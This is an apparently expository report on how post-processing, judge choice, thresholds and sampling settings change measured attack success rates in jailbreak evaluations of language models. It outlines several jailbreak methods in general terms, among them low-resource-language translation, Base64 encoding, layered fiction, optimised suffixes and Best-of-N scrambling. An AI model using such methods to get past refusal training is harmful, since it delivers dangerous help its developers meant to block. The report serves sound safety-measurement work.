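# Post-processing choices that change measured harmfulness in AI safety evaluations

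## From a model's output to an attack success rate

Developers train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with fraud or making weapons. A jailbreak is a way of altering such a request, for example by rewording or translating it, so that the model answers it anyway. To measure how well a model resists, researchers give it a set of harmful requests, with or without a jailbreak, and count how often it gives harmful help. They usually report the attack success rate (ASR), most often the share of requests for which the model gave a response that counts as a success. Because reading thousands of responses by hand is slow, they usually count successes with an automatic procedure called a judge.

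Post-processing is any operation on a saved model output before the judge reads it, such as shortening it, stripping its formatting, translating it or discarding it. Papers often don't describe it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reviewed jailbreak studies and found that definitions of the attack success rate (ASR) were frequently ambiguous and that the accompanying code often lacked the calculation. Readers who can't determine how the ASR was calculated are unlikely to be able to determine how the outputs were processed beforehand.

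### One request through the pipeline

Suppose a test treats helping biscuit thieves as harmful, and one of its 100 requests is "Explain how to open the office biscuit tin without making a noise." The tester translates the request into Welsh, hoping the model's refusal training is weaker in that language, and sends it to the model.

The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and sampling settings such as temperature determine how the software picks one. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, and raising the temperature gives less probable tokens a better chance. The answer ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches the generation limit, which is the maximum number of tokens it may write. Software then converts the tokens into text, which removes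 many whitespace characters (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025, *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*).

The evaluation code now processes the saved Welsh answer. It may cut the answer to the judge input limit, the maximum length it passes to the judge. It may also clean the answer, for instance by removing formatting or the reasoning trace that some models write before their final answer. Next, it may translate the Welsh into English, which is called back-translation. If the tester had used Base64 (a scheme that rewrites text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols), the code would decode the answer instead. A filter may then discard the response if it is blank. Otherwise, the response goes to the judge, which in this example gives it 0.625 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores above 0.5 count as successes, so the biscuit request adds one to the total, which the code then divides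 by 100.

A different choice at almost any step could have turned this success into a failure. For example, if the useful advice (wrap the lid in a tea towel) comes in the last paragraph and the judge's input limit cuts off that paragraph, the judge receives only a friendly introduction.

In symbols, with one response per request:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(q_i,\, g(y_i))$$

Here *n* is the number of requests, *q* is a request, *y* is the model's output, *g* is the post-processing, and *J* is the judge's verdict after any threshold, 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. The request *q* is the original English, not the Welsh version the model received. The function *g* combines several operations, and their order matters. For example, cutting the Welsh text at 500 characters and then translating it leaves different words from translating first and then cutting. Filtering fits the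 formula least well because it can change *n*. Dropping a blank response reduces *n* by one, while counting it as a refusal keeps *n* the same and adds a zero to the sum.

Published definitions tend to omit *g*, which amounts to assuming that the judge receives exactly what the model wrote. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours, applies its classifier directly to a completion of *T* tokens. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise write the judge as a function of the prompt and the system's response. Both notations do include generation settings. *HarmBench* specifies the number of tokens, and Chouldechova and colleagues use a set of parameters that includes temperature and maximum length.

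### A share of requests or a share of responses

Testers often collect several responses to each request, and can then compute the ASR over responses or over requests. Suppose they collect five responses to each of ten requests, and the judge marks five of the fifty responses harmful. The rate over responses is 10%. The rate over requests, which counts a request if any of its responses is harmful, is also 10% if all five harmful responses came from the same request, but 50% if they came from five different requests.

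*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses the rate over requests, counting a request as a success if any of its K allowed responses passes (best-of-K). Chouldechova and colleagues observe that the name "attack success rate" is misleading here, because it suggests a fraction of attacks when most studies report a fraction of goals met. The HarmBench formula, however, averages over test cases, which are the individual attack prompts aimed at one behaviour.

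The same saved data can be used to calculate either the share of responses that are successful attacks or the share of requests with at least one such response. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), averages the scores of repeated responses to a request by default, and UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* lists the maximum as an alternative. If verdicts are yes-or-no and every request has the same number of responses, the average leads to the rate over responses and the maximum leads to the rate over requests.

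### What each kind of judge reads

Keyword matching is the simplest judge. It searches the response for phrases from a list of refusals, such as "I cannot", and counts a success if it finds none. It does not use the request. Nguyen and colleagues stress that it does not test whether the response answers the question or contains anything useful. A response of one irrelevant word would therefore count as a success, as would an echo, a response that only translates the Welsh request back into English.

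A classifier judge is a model trained to label responses as harmful or harmless. HarmBench's classifier takes the harmful behaviour and the completion as input and returns 1 or 0. Nguyen and colleagues used an older classifier, which Huang and colleagues released in 2023. Its training data were pairs of responses in which human annotators had preferred one to the other for helpfulness and harmlessness. It gives each response a risk score, and anything above 0.5 counts as a success. How such a judge labels a text depends on the examples it was trained on, and Beyer and colleagues warn that new attacks and defences can produce responses very unlike those examples. Post-processing can plausibly do the same, for example by giving the judge half a sentence or a clumsy machine translation.

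A prompted judge is a general language model given written scoring instructions, the original request and the processed response, so it can check whether the response answers the request. That makes it the most demanding of the three, but not necessarily reliable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked such judges against 6,442 human-verified samples and found them on average only slightly better than a coin flip.

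### The StrongREJECT score

The best-known set of instructions for a prompted judge comes from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. Their rubric asks whether the model refused, how specific the response was and how convincing it was, the last two on a scale from 1 to 5. The judge writes out its reasoning before it gives the numbers. A refusal scores zero. For any other response, with specificity *s* and convincingness *c*,

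$$\text{score} = \frac{s + c - 2}{8}$$

The formula rescales each rating to between 0 and 1, by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4, and then averages the two. If the judge rates the biscuit answer 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness, the score is 5/8, or 0.625. If cutting off the tea towel lowers specificity to 2, the score drops to 3/8, which is a failure at a threshold of 0.5.

Souly and colleagues chose these two qualities from ten candidates because they best predicted the team's own ratings on a set of 15 prompts. They gave every refusal a score of zero after noticing that a model's answer to an irrelevant question could still look specific and convincing. The rubric also defines "refusal" broadly, as any response without specific information that would help with the request, even if the tone is willing. Keyword matching would not count such a willing but unhelpful response as a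 refusal.

Turning the scores into an ASR requires a threshold and a rule for scores that fall exactly on it. Nguyen and colleagues count scores above 0.5, while a worked example in the Inspect documentation counts scores at or above 0.5. Of the 25 possible pairs of ratings, five score exactly 0.5 (3 and 3, for instance), so the first rule counts ten pairs and the second counts fifteen. Forgetting to rescale would cause a larger error. The plain average of two ratings from 1 to 5 is never below 1, so every response not marked as a refusal would exceed a threshold of 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues report that the thesis behind their study printed the equation without the rescaling step.

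Some studies skip the threshold and average the scores. Souly and colleagues report an average score for each jailbreak, and an average of 0.37 does not mean that 37% of requests succeeded. Still, the average score and the success rate are often close. For DeepInception, an attack that wraps the request in layers of fiction, Nguyen and colleagues found 32% of requests above the threshold on the model Vicuna and a mean score of 0.2675. For several other attacks the two figures were nearly equal, which would happen if most scores were close to 0 or 1.

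The judge's reply is also text that software must process. UK AISI's version of the *StrongREJECT* rubric uses a regular expression, a search pattern for text, to extract the three ratings from the reply. According to StrongREJECT's documentation, if a reply is invalid and the user has supplied a list of judge models, the original code sends the response to the next model on the list. Two responses in the same experiment can therefore be scored by different judges.

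### Re-scoring saved outputs or generating new ones

Two ASRs may differ because the model wrote something different (a change in *y*), the judge received a different version of the same text (a change in *g*), or the judge misclassified the text it received (an error in *J*). Researchers can identify the cause with an experiment, but not from a single percentage.

To isolate the effect of post-processing, a researcher can save the outputs once and score them repeatedly with the same judge, changing one step of *g* at a time. Any difference in scores then comes from the change in the judge's input or from randomness in the judge. The researcher can also compare judges on the same outputs by keeping *g* fixed. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* describes how to use Inspect to generate responses without scoring them, apply a different scorer to the log later, and keep the old scores alongside the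 new ones.

Changing the sampling settings or the generation limit is another kind of experiment, because the model writes new text. A judge may receive similar text under a generation limit of 200 tokens and a judge input limit of 200 tokens, but with the generation limit the model never writes the rest of the answer, so re-scoring cannot recover it. Papers do not always make clear which limit applies. Beyer and colleagues found no consistent standard, with some work fixing the number of tokens the judge receives and other work fixing the number the model generates.

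Re-scoring outputs with a second judge does not always remove the first judge's influence. Some attacks use a judge while they run and stop as soon as it reports a success, so that judge affects which outputs exist to be re-scored. The way responses are selected for scoring also affects comparisons between judges. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, keyword matching counted a request as a success if any response lacked a refusal phrase. The classifier judged only one response, picked by a separate scoring model, while the prompted judge scored all of them and the highest score was kept. As Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, the differences between their three ASRs therefore reflect the whole procedures and not just the judges.

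The literature uses "decoding" for two different operations. In work on text generation, it means choosing the tokens the model writes, as in "greedy decoding", which always takes the most probable token. In work on encoded requests, it means turning Base64 or a cipher back into readable text, which changes what the judge receives but not what the model wrote. From here on, this report calls the first "sampling settings" and the second "deciphering".

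### Researcher degrees of freedom

Psychologists encountered the problem of unreported choices earlier. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the decisions a study leaves open, such as when to stop collecting data, which observations to exclude and which measures to combine. In about 30 articles, they found various rules for deciding which reaction times were "too slow", including cut-offs from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds, and none of these rules was necessarily wrong. They then simulated data with no real effect and analysed it using four common degrees of freedom. At least one analysis was statistically significant in 60.7% of the simulated samples, compared with the nominal 5%. They wrote that exploiting these freedoms is "not the by-product of malicious intent" but happens because the right decision is unclear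 and the researcher wants a significant result. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) later recalled that many researchers, themselves included, readily admitted to dropping measures or participants to reach significance, and thought it about as wrong as jaywalking.

Safety evaluations leave at least as many choices open. GCG is an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to the request. Beyer and colleagues ran it against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in six configurations that a careful researcher might have used. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85% across the five with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) and was 47% in the one without. The configurations changed the attack and the model's output, so the results don't measure the size of post-processing effects, but they show how much ASR can vary between reasonable set-ups.

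The simulated psychology researcher tries several analyses and reports the one that works, but an ASR can mislead without any such search. Suppose two teams each test a model on 100 requests, and each gets 40 harmful responses, 40 refusals and 20 blanks. One team drops the blanks and reports an ASR of 50%, while the other counts them as refusals and reports 40%. Each team made one defensible choice, perhaps by accepting a software default, but unless both disclose their choices, readers will conclude that the second team's model is safer.

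## How far judges disagree and how often they are wrong

A judge makes a false positive when it labels a harmless response harmful, and a false negative when it labels a harmful response harmless. Both errors are common, and their rates vary with the model and the attack under test. A researcher who finds that a post-processing step moves the ASR by five points therefore needs to know how often the judge was wrong before and after the change.

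### How errors change the measured rate

Take the simplest case, with one response per request. Let *p* be the share of responses that are truly harmful, *s* the share of those harmful responses that the judge catches, and *f* the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless responses that the judge labels harmful. Then

$$\text{measured ASR} = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Nguyen and colleagues use the same formula to explain why a reported rate can differ from the true one. Suppose 10% of responses are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The measured ASR is 9% plus 4.5%, or 13.5%. If the false-positive rate rises to 15%, the measured ASR becomes 22.5%, although the model's responses are the same. False positives have a large effect here because 90% of the responses are harmless and any of them could be wrongly flagged. At a 15% false-positive rate, even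 a model that never gave a harmful response would get an ASR of 15%.

False negatives limit how high the measured ASR can be. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) calls a jailbreak universal if its ASR exceeds 75% in at least one of five areas of misuse, such as chemical weapons. If a judge caught 70% of harmful responses and made no false positives, the measured ASR could never exceed 70%, so no jailbreak would count as universal, even one that worked every time.

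Errors also shrink real differences between models. If *s* and *f* are the same for two models, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by *s* − *f*. With the original 90% and 5%, a true gap of 10 points appears as 8.5 points, and the models stay in the right order. If *s* or *f* differs between the models, a gap can appear between two equally safe models, or the order can reverse. Post-processing can also create a false gap between two measurements of the same model, because changing the text can change *s* and *f*.

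A judge can report the correct ASR and still mislabel individual responses. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey and benchmark of jailbreak research, measures a judge's disagreement with people as the difference between the ASR from human labels and the ASR from the judge. That difference can be zero when errors in opposite directions cancel out. For example, if 10% of responses are harmful, a judge that catches 55% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest reports an ASR of 5.5% plus 4.5%, which is the correct 10%. If a cleaning step then removed every false positive, the judge would make fewer mistakes, but the ASR would fall to 5.5%, further from the true 10%.

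### Disagreement between judges

Comparing judges with each other takes less work than comparing them with people. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using 50 requests from AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests. The attacks included fictional scenarios, persuasion, automatic rewriting and optimised strings of characters. Averaged over all attacks and models, keyword matching counted 68.3% of requests as successes, the classifier judge counted 20.0%, and the prompted judge (Qwen3-30B with the StrongREJECT instructions) counted 26.8%.

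The classifier looks slightly stricter than the prompted judge on these averages, but which one was stricter depended on the attack. For DeepInception, the layered-fiction attack, the classifier counted none of 150 cases as successes and the prompted judge counted 56. For low-resource languages, the classifier counted far more successes than the prompted judge.

Some of these gaps may come from selection, since the three judges did not always score the same response. Selection can't explain the gap for DeepInception, which produced only one response per request. Without independent human labels, the study can't establish whether the classifier missed 56 successful responses or the prompted judge wrongly counted them as successes. Nobody checked the accuracy of Qwen3-30B as a judge in this setting either, and two of the attacks also used it to write or select prompts.

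Beyer and colleagues compared two judges on a much larger set of 5,269,564 responses, which they collected by running 10 attacks against 25 models with 300 HarmBench requests. One judge was HarmBench's classifier. The other was a small model that the StrongREJECT team had fine-tuned for scoring, with scores above 0.5 counting as successes. StrongREJECT's judge gave consistently lower ASRs, as Beyer and colleagues expected from its stricter definition of success.

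The gap between judges varied, with differences of up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models, so readers cannot apply a constant correction when comparing studies. It varied considerably even among four models derived from the same base model, Mistral 7B. Further training can therefore change one judge's ratings of a model's responses more than another's, which complicates testing whether a new safety method works.

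Beyer and colleagues scored every intermediate attempt in each attack, so a single false positive could make a failed attack count as a success. Judges' errors therefore probably mattered more than they would with one response per request. This comparison also had no human labels. When two judges disagree about a response, at least one must disagree with any human label, but the judges may disagree partly because they define harmful help differently.

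Newer judges still disagree. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 10,389 scripted conversations that lead a model towards harmful help over several turns. They scored five models with two recently released judges, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The table gives the share of conversations each judge counted as successful on the first attempt.

| Model tested | Qwen3Guard | gpt-oss-safeguard | Gap in points |
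|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 73.5% | 43.9% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | 42.9% | 32.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 58.6% | 48.8% | 9.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 54.7% | 58.6% | −3.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 68.0% | 59.3% | 8.7 |

The gap is about 30 points for two models and less than 10 for the other three. Qwen3-8B has the highest ASR of the five under Qwen3Guard and the lowest under gpt-oss-safeguard, so which model looks safest depends on the judge.

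Agreement between judges also depends on the topic. On responses from the DeepSeek model, Qwen3Guard's agreement with a prompted GPT judge was 91% for financial crime but only 22% for unlicensed legal or governance advice. People might also disagree more about whether unlicensed legal advice is harmful than about whether financial crime is.

### Comparison with human labels

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 responses from HarmBench's validation set. Three people had labelled each response, and Gao treated the majority label as correct. One judge was HarmBench's classifier, and the other three were small open models prompted to answer "Yes" or "No".

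| Judge | Harmful responses caught | Precision | Share of all responses flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 83.5% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 81.0% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 94.0% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 88.9% | 3% |

Precision is the share of flagged responses that people also labelled harmful. The last column follows from Gao's other figures, which imply that people labelled about 270 of the 596 responses (45%) harmful. The same saved responses would therefore have an ASR of 53% with one judge and 3% with another.

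The classifier and the prompted judges made opposite errors. The classifier caught nearly all the harmful responses but also flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. Qwen2.5-7B flagged only about 1% of the harmless responses but missed more than four fifths of the harmful ones. With Qwen2.5-7B's error rates, a true drop of 10 percentage points in the share of harmful responses would appear as a drop of less than 2.

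These results probably make prompted judges look worse than they usually are. Gao used small models and did not tune their instructions, whose wording Gao acknowledges may explain some of the missed harm. The HarmBench classifier also had an advantage because HarmBench's developers built this set of responses to validate it.

The classifier's false-positive rate depends on the harmless responses in the test. *JailbreakBench* (2024), another jailbreak benchmark, compared six judges and found a false-positive rate of 26.8% for the same classifier, mostly because of errors on 100 benign examples from XSTest. XSTest includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to stab a balloon. *JailbreakBench* instead chose a prompted judge, the much larger Llama-3-70B, which it found comparable to GPT-4. This judge had a relatively low false-positive rate, and the paper accepted that its caution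 in labelling responses harmful might lower the ASR of every attack.

The model under test can affect both how often a judge errs and whether it flags harmless responses or misses harmful ones. Song and colleagues compared two judges, the classifier Llama Guard and a prompted GPT model, with human labels. Llama Guard's false-positive rate was 60% on responses from the DeepSeek model but 2.4% on those from Llama 3.1-8B. The GPT judge agreed with the human labels on 91% of responses from GPT-4.1 mini but only 13% of those from DeepSeek, where all of its errors were missed harm. Validating the GPT judge on GPT-4.1 mini alone would not have revealed this problem.

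A judge that errs more often on one model's responses than on another's can create an apparent safety difference between them. Beyer and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the 313 StrongREJECT requests. They estimated from a chart that the automated judge had counted 87.5% of o1's responses and 78.9% of Claude's as safe, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.004). A human check in the original study put the figures at 92% and 90%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.38).

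The gap in ASR over requests shrank from 8.6 points to 2. If the judge caught every harmful response, the formula above implies that it wrongly flagged about 12% of Claude's harmless responses and about 5% of o1's. Most of o1's apparent safety advantage on this test would then have come from the judge's errors. Beyer and colleagues say the original study's conclusions remain sound because they also rest on larger internal datasets.

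### Near-chance accuracy on contested responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives the most pessimistic estimate. Its researchers attacked four open models, ranging from Gemma-3-1B to Qwen-3-32B, with 100 HarmBench requests. People rated selected responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or higher as harmful. They compared these labels with the verdicts of four judges: Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3.

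The main test of accuracy used 2,746 responses, selected so that half were harmful and half harmless, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The accuracy of HarmBench's classifier ranged from 45% on unmodified requests to Llama-3.1-8B to 58% on unmodified requests to Gemma-27B. Changing the threshold for a harmful verdict would not have helped much. On Llama-3.1-8B, the chance that JailJudge scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack. A vote among judges was not a reliable remedy either, because on several requests the judges agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict.

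Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It gives the number of human labels as 6,642 in two places and 6,442 in another. The larger number is probably right, since the researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and paid for labels on another 4,272. The paper also reports 1,437 harmful responses (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%). These percentages are probably swapped, because 1,437 is 22% of 6,642 and the paper reports fewer responses at higher harm ratings. Average accuracy before the researchers removed the hardest requests is 57% in the text and 53% in a figure caption. These discrepancies don't change the finding that accuracy was close to chance.

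The way the researchers chose responses for labelling matters more. They first scored every response with StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge, and people labelled only those it flagged as harmful. This saved a lot of work, because most attacks fail and one attack made as many as 10,000 attempts per request. But it excluded plain refusals, which almost any judge would label correctly, so hard cases are heavily overrepresented in the sample, including many responses that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged. The sample also contains no harmful responses that StrongREJECT failed to flag.

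Automated judges agree well with people on ordinary responses. HarmBench's classifier matched the majority human label on 90% of the responses in Gao's test, and Llama Guard matched people on 93% of Llama 3.1-8B's responses in the MultiBreak study. Even the three experts who labelled 200 jailbreak responses for *JailbreakBench* agreed with each other only about 95% of the time, so a judge could hardly be expected to do much better.

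A judge can agree with people on most responses and still do no better than chance on the contested ones. Suppose a test produces 1,000 responses, one per request. The judge correctly labels 900 plain refusals and guesses at random on the other 100, which are contested. It is right about roughly 950 responses, so it agrees with people about 95% of the time. If only 20 of the contested responses are harmful, the judge still flags about half of the 100 and reports an ASR of about 5%, when the true figure is 2%.

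The reply is right about ordinary responses, but that doesn't make the ASR trustworthy, because plain refusals raise the agreement figure while contested responses largely determine the ASR. Post-processing is also likely to matter most for contested responses. A refusal usually remains a refusal without its formatting, but a vague or half-finished answer might be labelled either way.

Raw agreement can also mislead when most responses are harmless. If 90% are harmless, a judge that labels everything harmless agrees with people 90% of the time but misses every harmful response. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. In Song and colleagues' human evaluation, Llama Guard agreed with people on 79% of responses from Qwen3-8B and 79% from GPT-4.1 mini, but kappa was only 0.12 and 0.34, respectively.

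### Correcting the ASR for judge errors

If people check a sample of flagged responses, researchers can estimate the judge's precision and multiply the ASR by it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses this correction. One of the attacks it tests, Best-of-N, sends many slightly scrambled copies of a request and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, this gave the judge thousands of chances to make a false positive, and Best-of-N had the highest ASR before the correction and the lowest after it.

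The correction is conservative when a request has several flagged responses, because only one of them needs to be truly harmful. If precision is 40% and the errors are independent, one flagged response gives a 40% chance of a real success, while three give 78%. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

Multiplying the measured ASR by the judge's precision removes false positives but does not add back the harmful responses the judge missed. In the formula, precision is *sp* divided by the measured ASR, so the corrected figure is *sp* rather than *p*. In the example with a measured ASR of 13.5%, precision is two thirds and the corrected ASR is 9%, slightly below the true 10%.

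That error is small because the judge in the example catches 90% of harmful responses. Gao recommends the correction but warns that it can't fix a judge that misses most harm, and Gao's data include one judge that it helps and one that it can't fix. With HarmBench's classifier as the judge, the correction lowers the ASR from 53% to 44%, close to the human figure of 45%. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, it lowers the ASR only from 8% to just under 8%, because almost everything that judge flagged was harmful.

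A full correction needs both error rates. Rearranging the formula gives

$$p = \frac{\text{measured ASR} - f}{s - f}$$

which recovers 10% from 13.5% in the example. To estimate *s*, people must also label some of the responses that the judge did not flag, or nobody will find the harm it missed. That is expensive when nearly all of those responses are refusals. The formula also becomes unreliable as *s* approaches *f*, since the judge then flags harmful and harmless responses at nearly the same rate and the denominator is close to zero.

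Researchers can't safely assume that a judge's precision on one test will hold on another, because precision depends on the share of responses that are harmful, even if *s* and *f* stay the same. With *s* at 90% and *f* at 5%, precision is 67% when 10% of responses are harmful but only 15% when 1% are. A judge that works tolerably on a model that often responds harmfully can therefore produce mostly false alarms on a model that rarely does.

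Beyer and colleagues recommend checking the judge by hand for each new attack or defence, for example on 100 responses. The judge's precision on complete responses may also differ from its precision on the same responses after they are cut, cleaned or translated.

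## Sampling settings and the number of responses

The attack success rate (ASR) depends on the sampling settings, and often more on the number of responses per request. A model that gives harmful help once in 100 tries will usually look safe if the tester asks once, but almost always look unsafe if the tester asks 400 times and counts any success.

### Temperature, top-k and top-p

At each step the model gives every token *i* a raw score *z*. The software divides the scores by the temperature *T* and converts them into probabilities:

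$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If an answer at temperature 1 begins with "Sorry" 92% of the time, "Sure" 7% and a third token 1%, the chance of "Sure" rises to 20% at temperature 2 and falls to about 0.6% at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 (greedy selection), the answer always begins with "Sorry".

Two other settings remove unlikely tokens before the software picks one. Top-k keeps only the *k* most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen limit. With a top-p limit of 0.9, only "Sorry" remains in the example, so the answer cannot begin with "Sure", even at temperature 1. A paper that reports only the temperature therefore does not fully describe its sampling settings.

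### Why testers choose greedy selection

In 2025, Beyer and colleagues described greedy selection as the dominant set-up in jailbreak research. It takes little compute because one response per request is enough, and in principle it gives the same output every time. Some researchers still prefer it for this consistency. For example, *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) set the temperature to 0 wherever possible to reduce sampling variance.

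Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much greedy selection (temperature 0) improves repeatability. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds (starting values for the random choices) at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response agreed with the result of repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen therefore recommends one response per request under greedy selection and several at higher temperatures.

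Greedy selection also helps when researchers compare two versions of a model. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a technique for speeding up models weakens their refusals. With greedy selection, each request had one outcome before the technique was applied and one after, so the researchers could count how many responses turned harmful and how many turned safe.

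A repeatable result can still be imprecise. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes on 150 requests give a 95% confidence interval from 41.7% to 58.3%. Rerunning the same test with greedy decoding does not narrow this interval.

### What greedy selection hides

Chat services usually sample their responses, so users see answers that a test with greedy decoding never produces. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of refusals, used a temperature of 0.7 for this reason. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) instead used each model's recommended settings, such as a temperature of 0.6 for one Qwen model and 1.1 for Seed-OSS-36B. This is closer to how people use each model, but the models were compared at different temperatures.

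In one example from *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), human labellers marked the greedy response to a request as safe, but several sampled responses to the same request were harmful. Angell, Singhal and colleagues looked for such cases on a much larger scale in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). They sent the 313 StrongREJECT requests to five models without any jailbreak, and collected one greedy response and 10,000 responses at temperature 1 for each request. StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge scored the responses, and a score of at least 0.75 counted as harmful. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful response.

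| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 sampled responses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The two columns differ in both temperature and number of responses, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of temperature. The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of requests that produced at least one harmful response in 10,000, not the share of responses that were harmful. If only one of the 10,000 responses to a request is harmful, a person who asks once would almost never see it. Rare harmful responses still matter for a large service. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing one, a million queries a day will produce one a day on average.

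Some of the increase may come from errors by the judge, which also wrongly flagged many responses in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. If it flagged one in 10,000 harmless responses, about 63% of requests would count as successes even for a model that never responded harmfully. Its error rate was probably lower on Olmo's responses, because only 17.9% of requests counted as successes for Olmo. That implies at most about 2 errors in 100,000 responses if they were spread evenly over requests. The judge may have erred more often on Llama's responses.

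Sampling thousands of responses is expensive, which is part of the case for greedy selection. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful responses more common, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each response by how likely the original model was to write it:

$$\text{estimated risk} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_{\text{original}}(y_i)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(y_i)}\, J(q, y_i)$$

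A harmful response that the unsafe version writes 100 times as often as the original counts as one hundredth of a success. The method matched estimates from plain sampling using one-tenth to one-twentieth as many responses. The judge's errors still affect the estimate, since *J* is the judge's verdict.

### Temperature and the average response

Temperature has a less consistent effect on the average response. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared temperatures 0 and 0.7 and found higher average harmfulness at 0.7 for every Llama-based model, but no discernible effect for Mistral-based models. In Larsen's test, full compliance was rarest at temperature 1, where it occurred in 3.0% of responses. Larsen suggests that the responses may have become too incoherent to help anyone, which would not make the model meaningfully safer.

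Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful requests on two Llama 2 chat models under 49 combinations of temperature, top-k and top-p, and collected 49 responses per request under each combination. They measured the attack success rate (ASR) both over single responses and over requests, counting a request as a success if any of its 49 responses succeeded. On the 13B model, the single-response ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the per-request ASR rose with temperature, top-k and top-p. On the 7B model, the single-response ASR also rose with temperature.

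The two rates can diverge because temperature changes how success is spread over requests. If two of ten requests always succeed at a low temperature and the other eight never do, both rates are 20%. If a higher temperature gives every request a 20% chance on each try, the rate over responses stays at 20%, but nearly every request succeeds at least once in 49 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on a given try, while others went from almost no chance to a small one.

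### The best-of-K formula

Let *p* now be the chance that one response to a particular request is a success. One response fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the responses are independent, all *K* fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*, so

$$P(\text{at least one success in } K) = 1 - (1-p)^K$$

If each response has a 1% chance of giving harmful help (*p* = 0.01), at least one of 90 responses will do so about 60% of the time. With 400 responses, this rises to 98%, although the chance on any single try is still 1%.

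False positives accumulate in the same way, with the judge's false-positive rate *f* in place of *p*. A judge with *f* = 0.01 will flag at least one of 100 harmless responses about 63% of the time, so a model that never produced anything harmful would have an ASR over requests of about 63%. A judge that performs very well on single responses can therefore be useless for best-of-100.

The successes counted in real tests include false positives. If a model gives harmful help once in 1,000 responses, and a judge flags 90% of harmful responses and 1% of the rest, the judge flags about 1.1% of all responses. With 100 responses per request, the true share of requests with at least one harmful response is 9.5%, but the measured share is about 67%.

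The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success and that tries are independent. Attacks that revise a prompt after each refusal break both assumptions. The judge's errors are probably not independent either, since responses to the same request resemble each other and may be misjudged in the same way. If a judge always errs on one request in 100 and never on the others, its average false-positive rate is 1%, but the ASR stays at 1% however many responses the tester collects.

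The formula also shouldn't be applied to an average over different requests. If one request in ten has a 10% chance per try and the other nine have none, the average is 1%. The formula then gives 60% after 90 tries, but the true figure can't exceed 10%.

### 100 responses to an unchanged request

Nguyen and colleagues tested repeated sampling by sending Llama 2-7B the 50 requests from their main study, without any jailbreak, and collecting 100 responses to each. They ran the model in Ollama at the software's default temperature of 0.8. With a single response per request, the model's ASR had been 0% with all three judges. With 100 responses, it was 100% with keyword matching, 80% with the classifier judge and 50% with the prompted judge.

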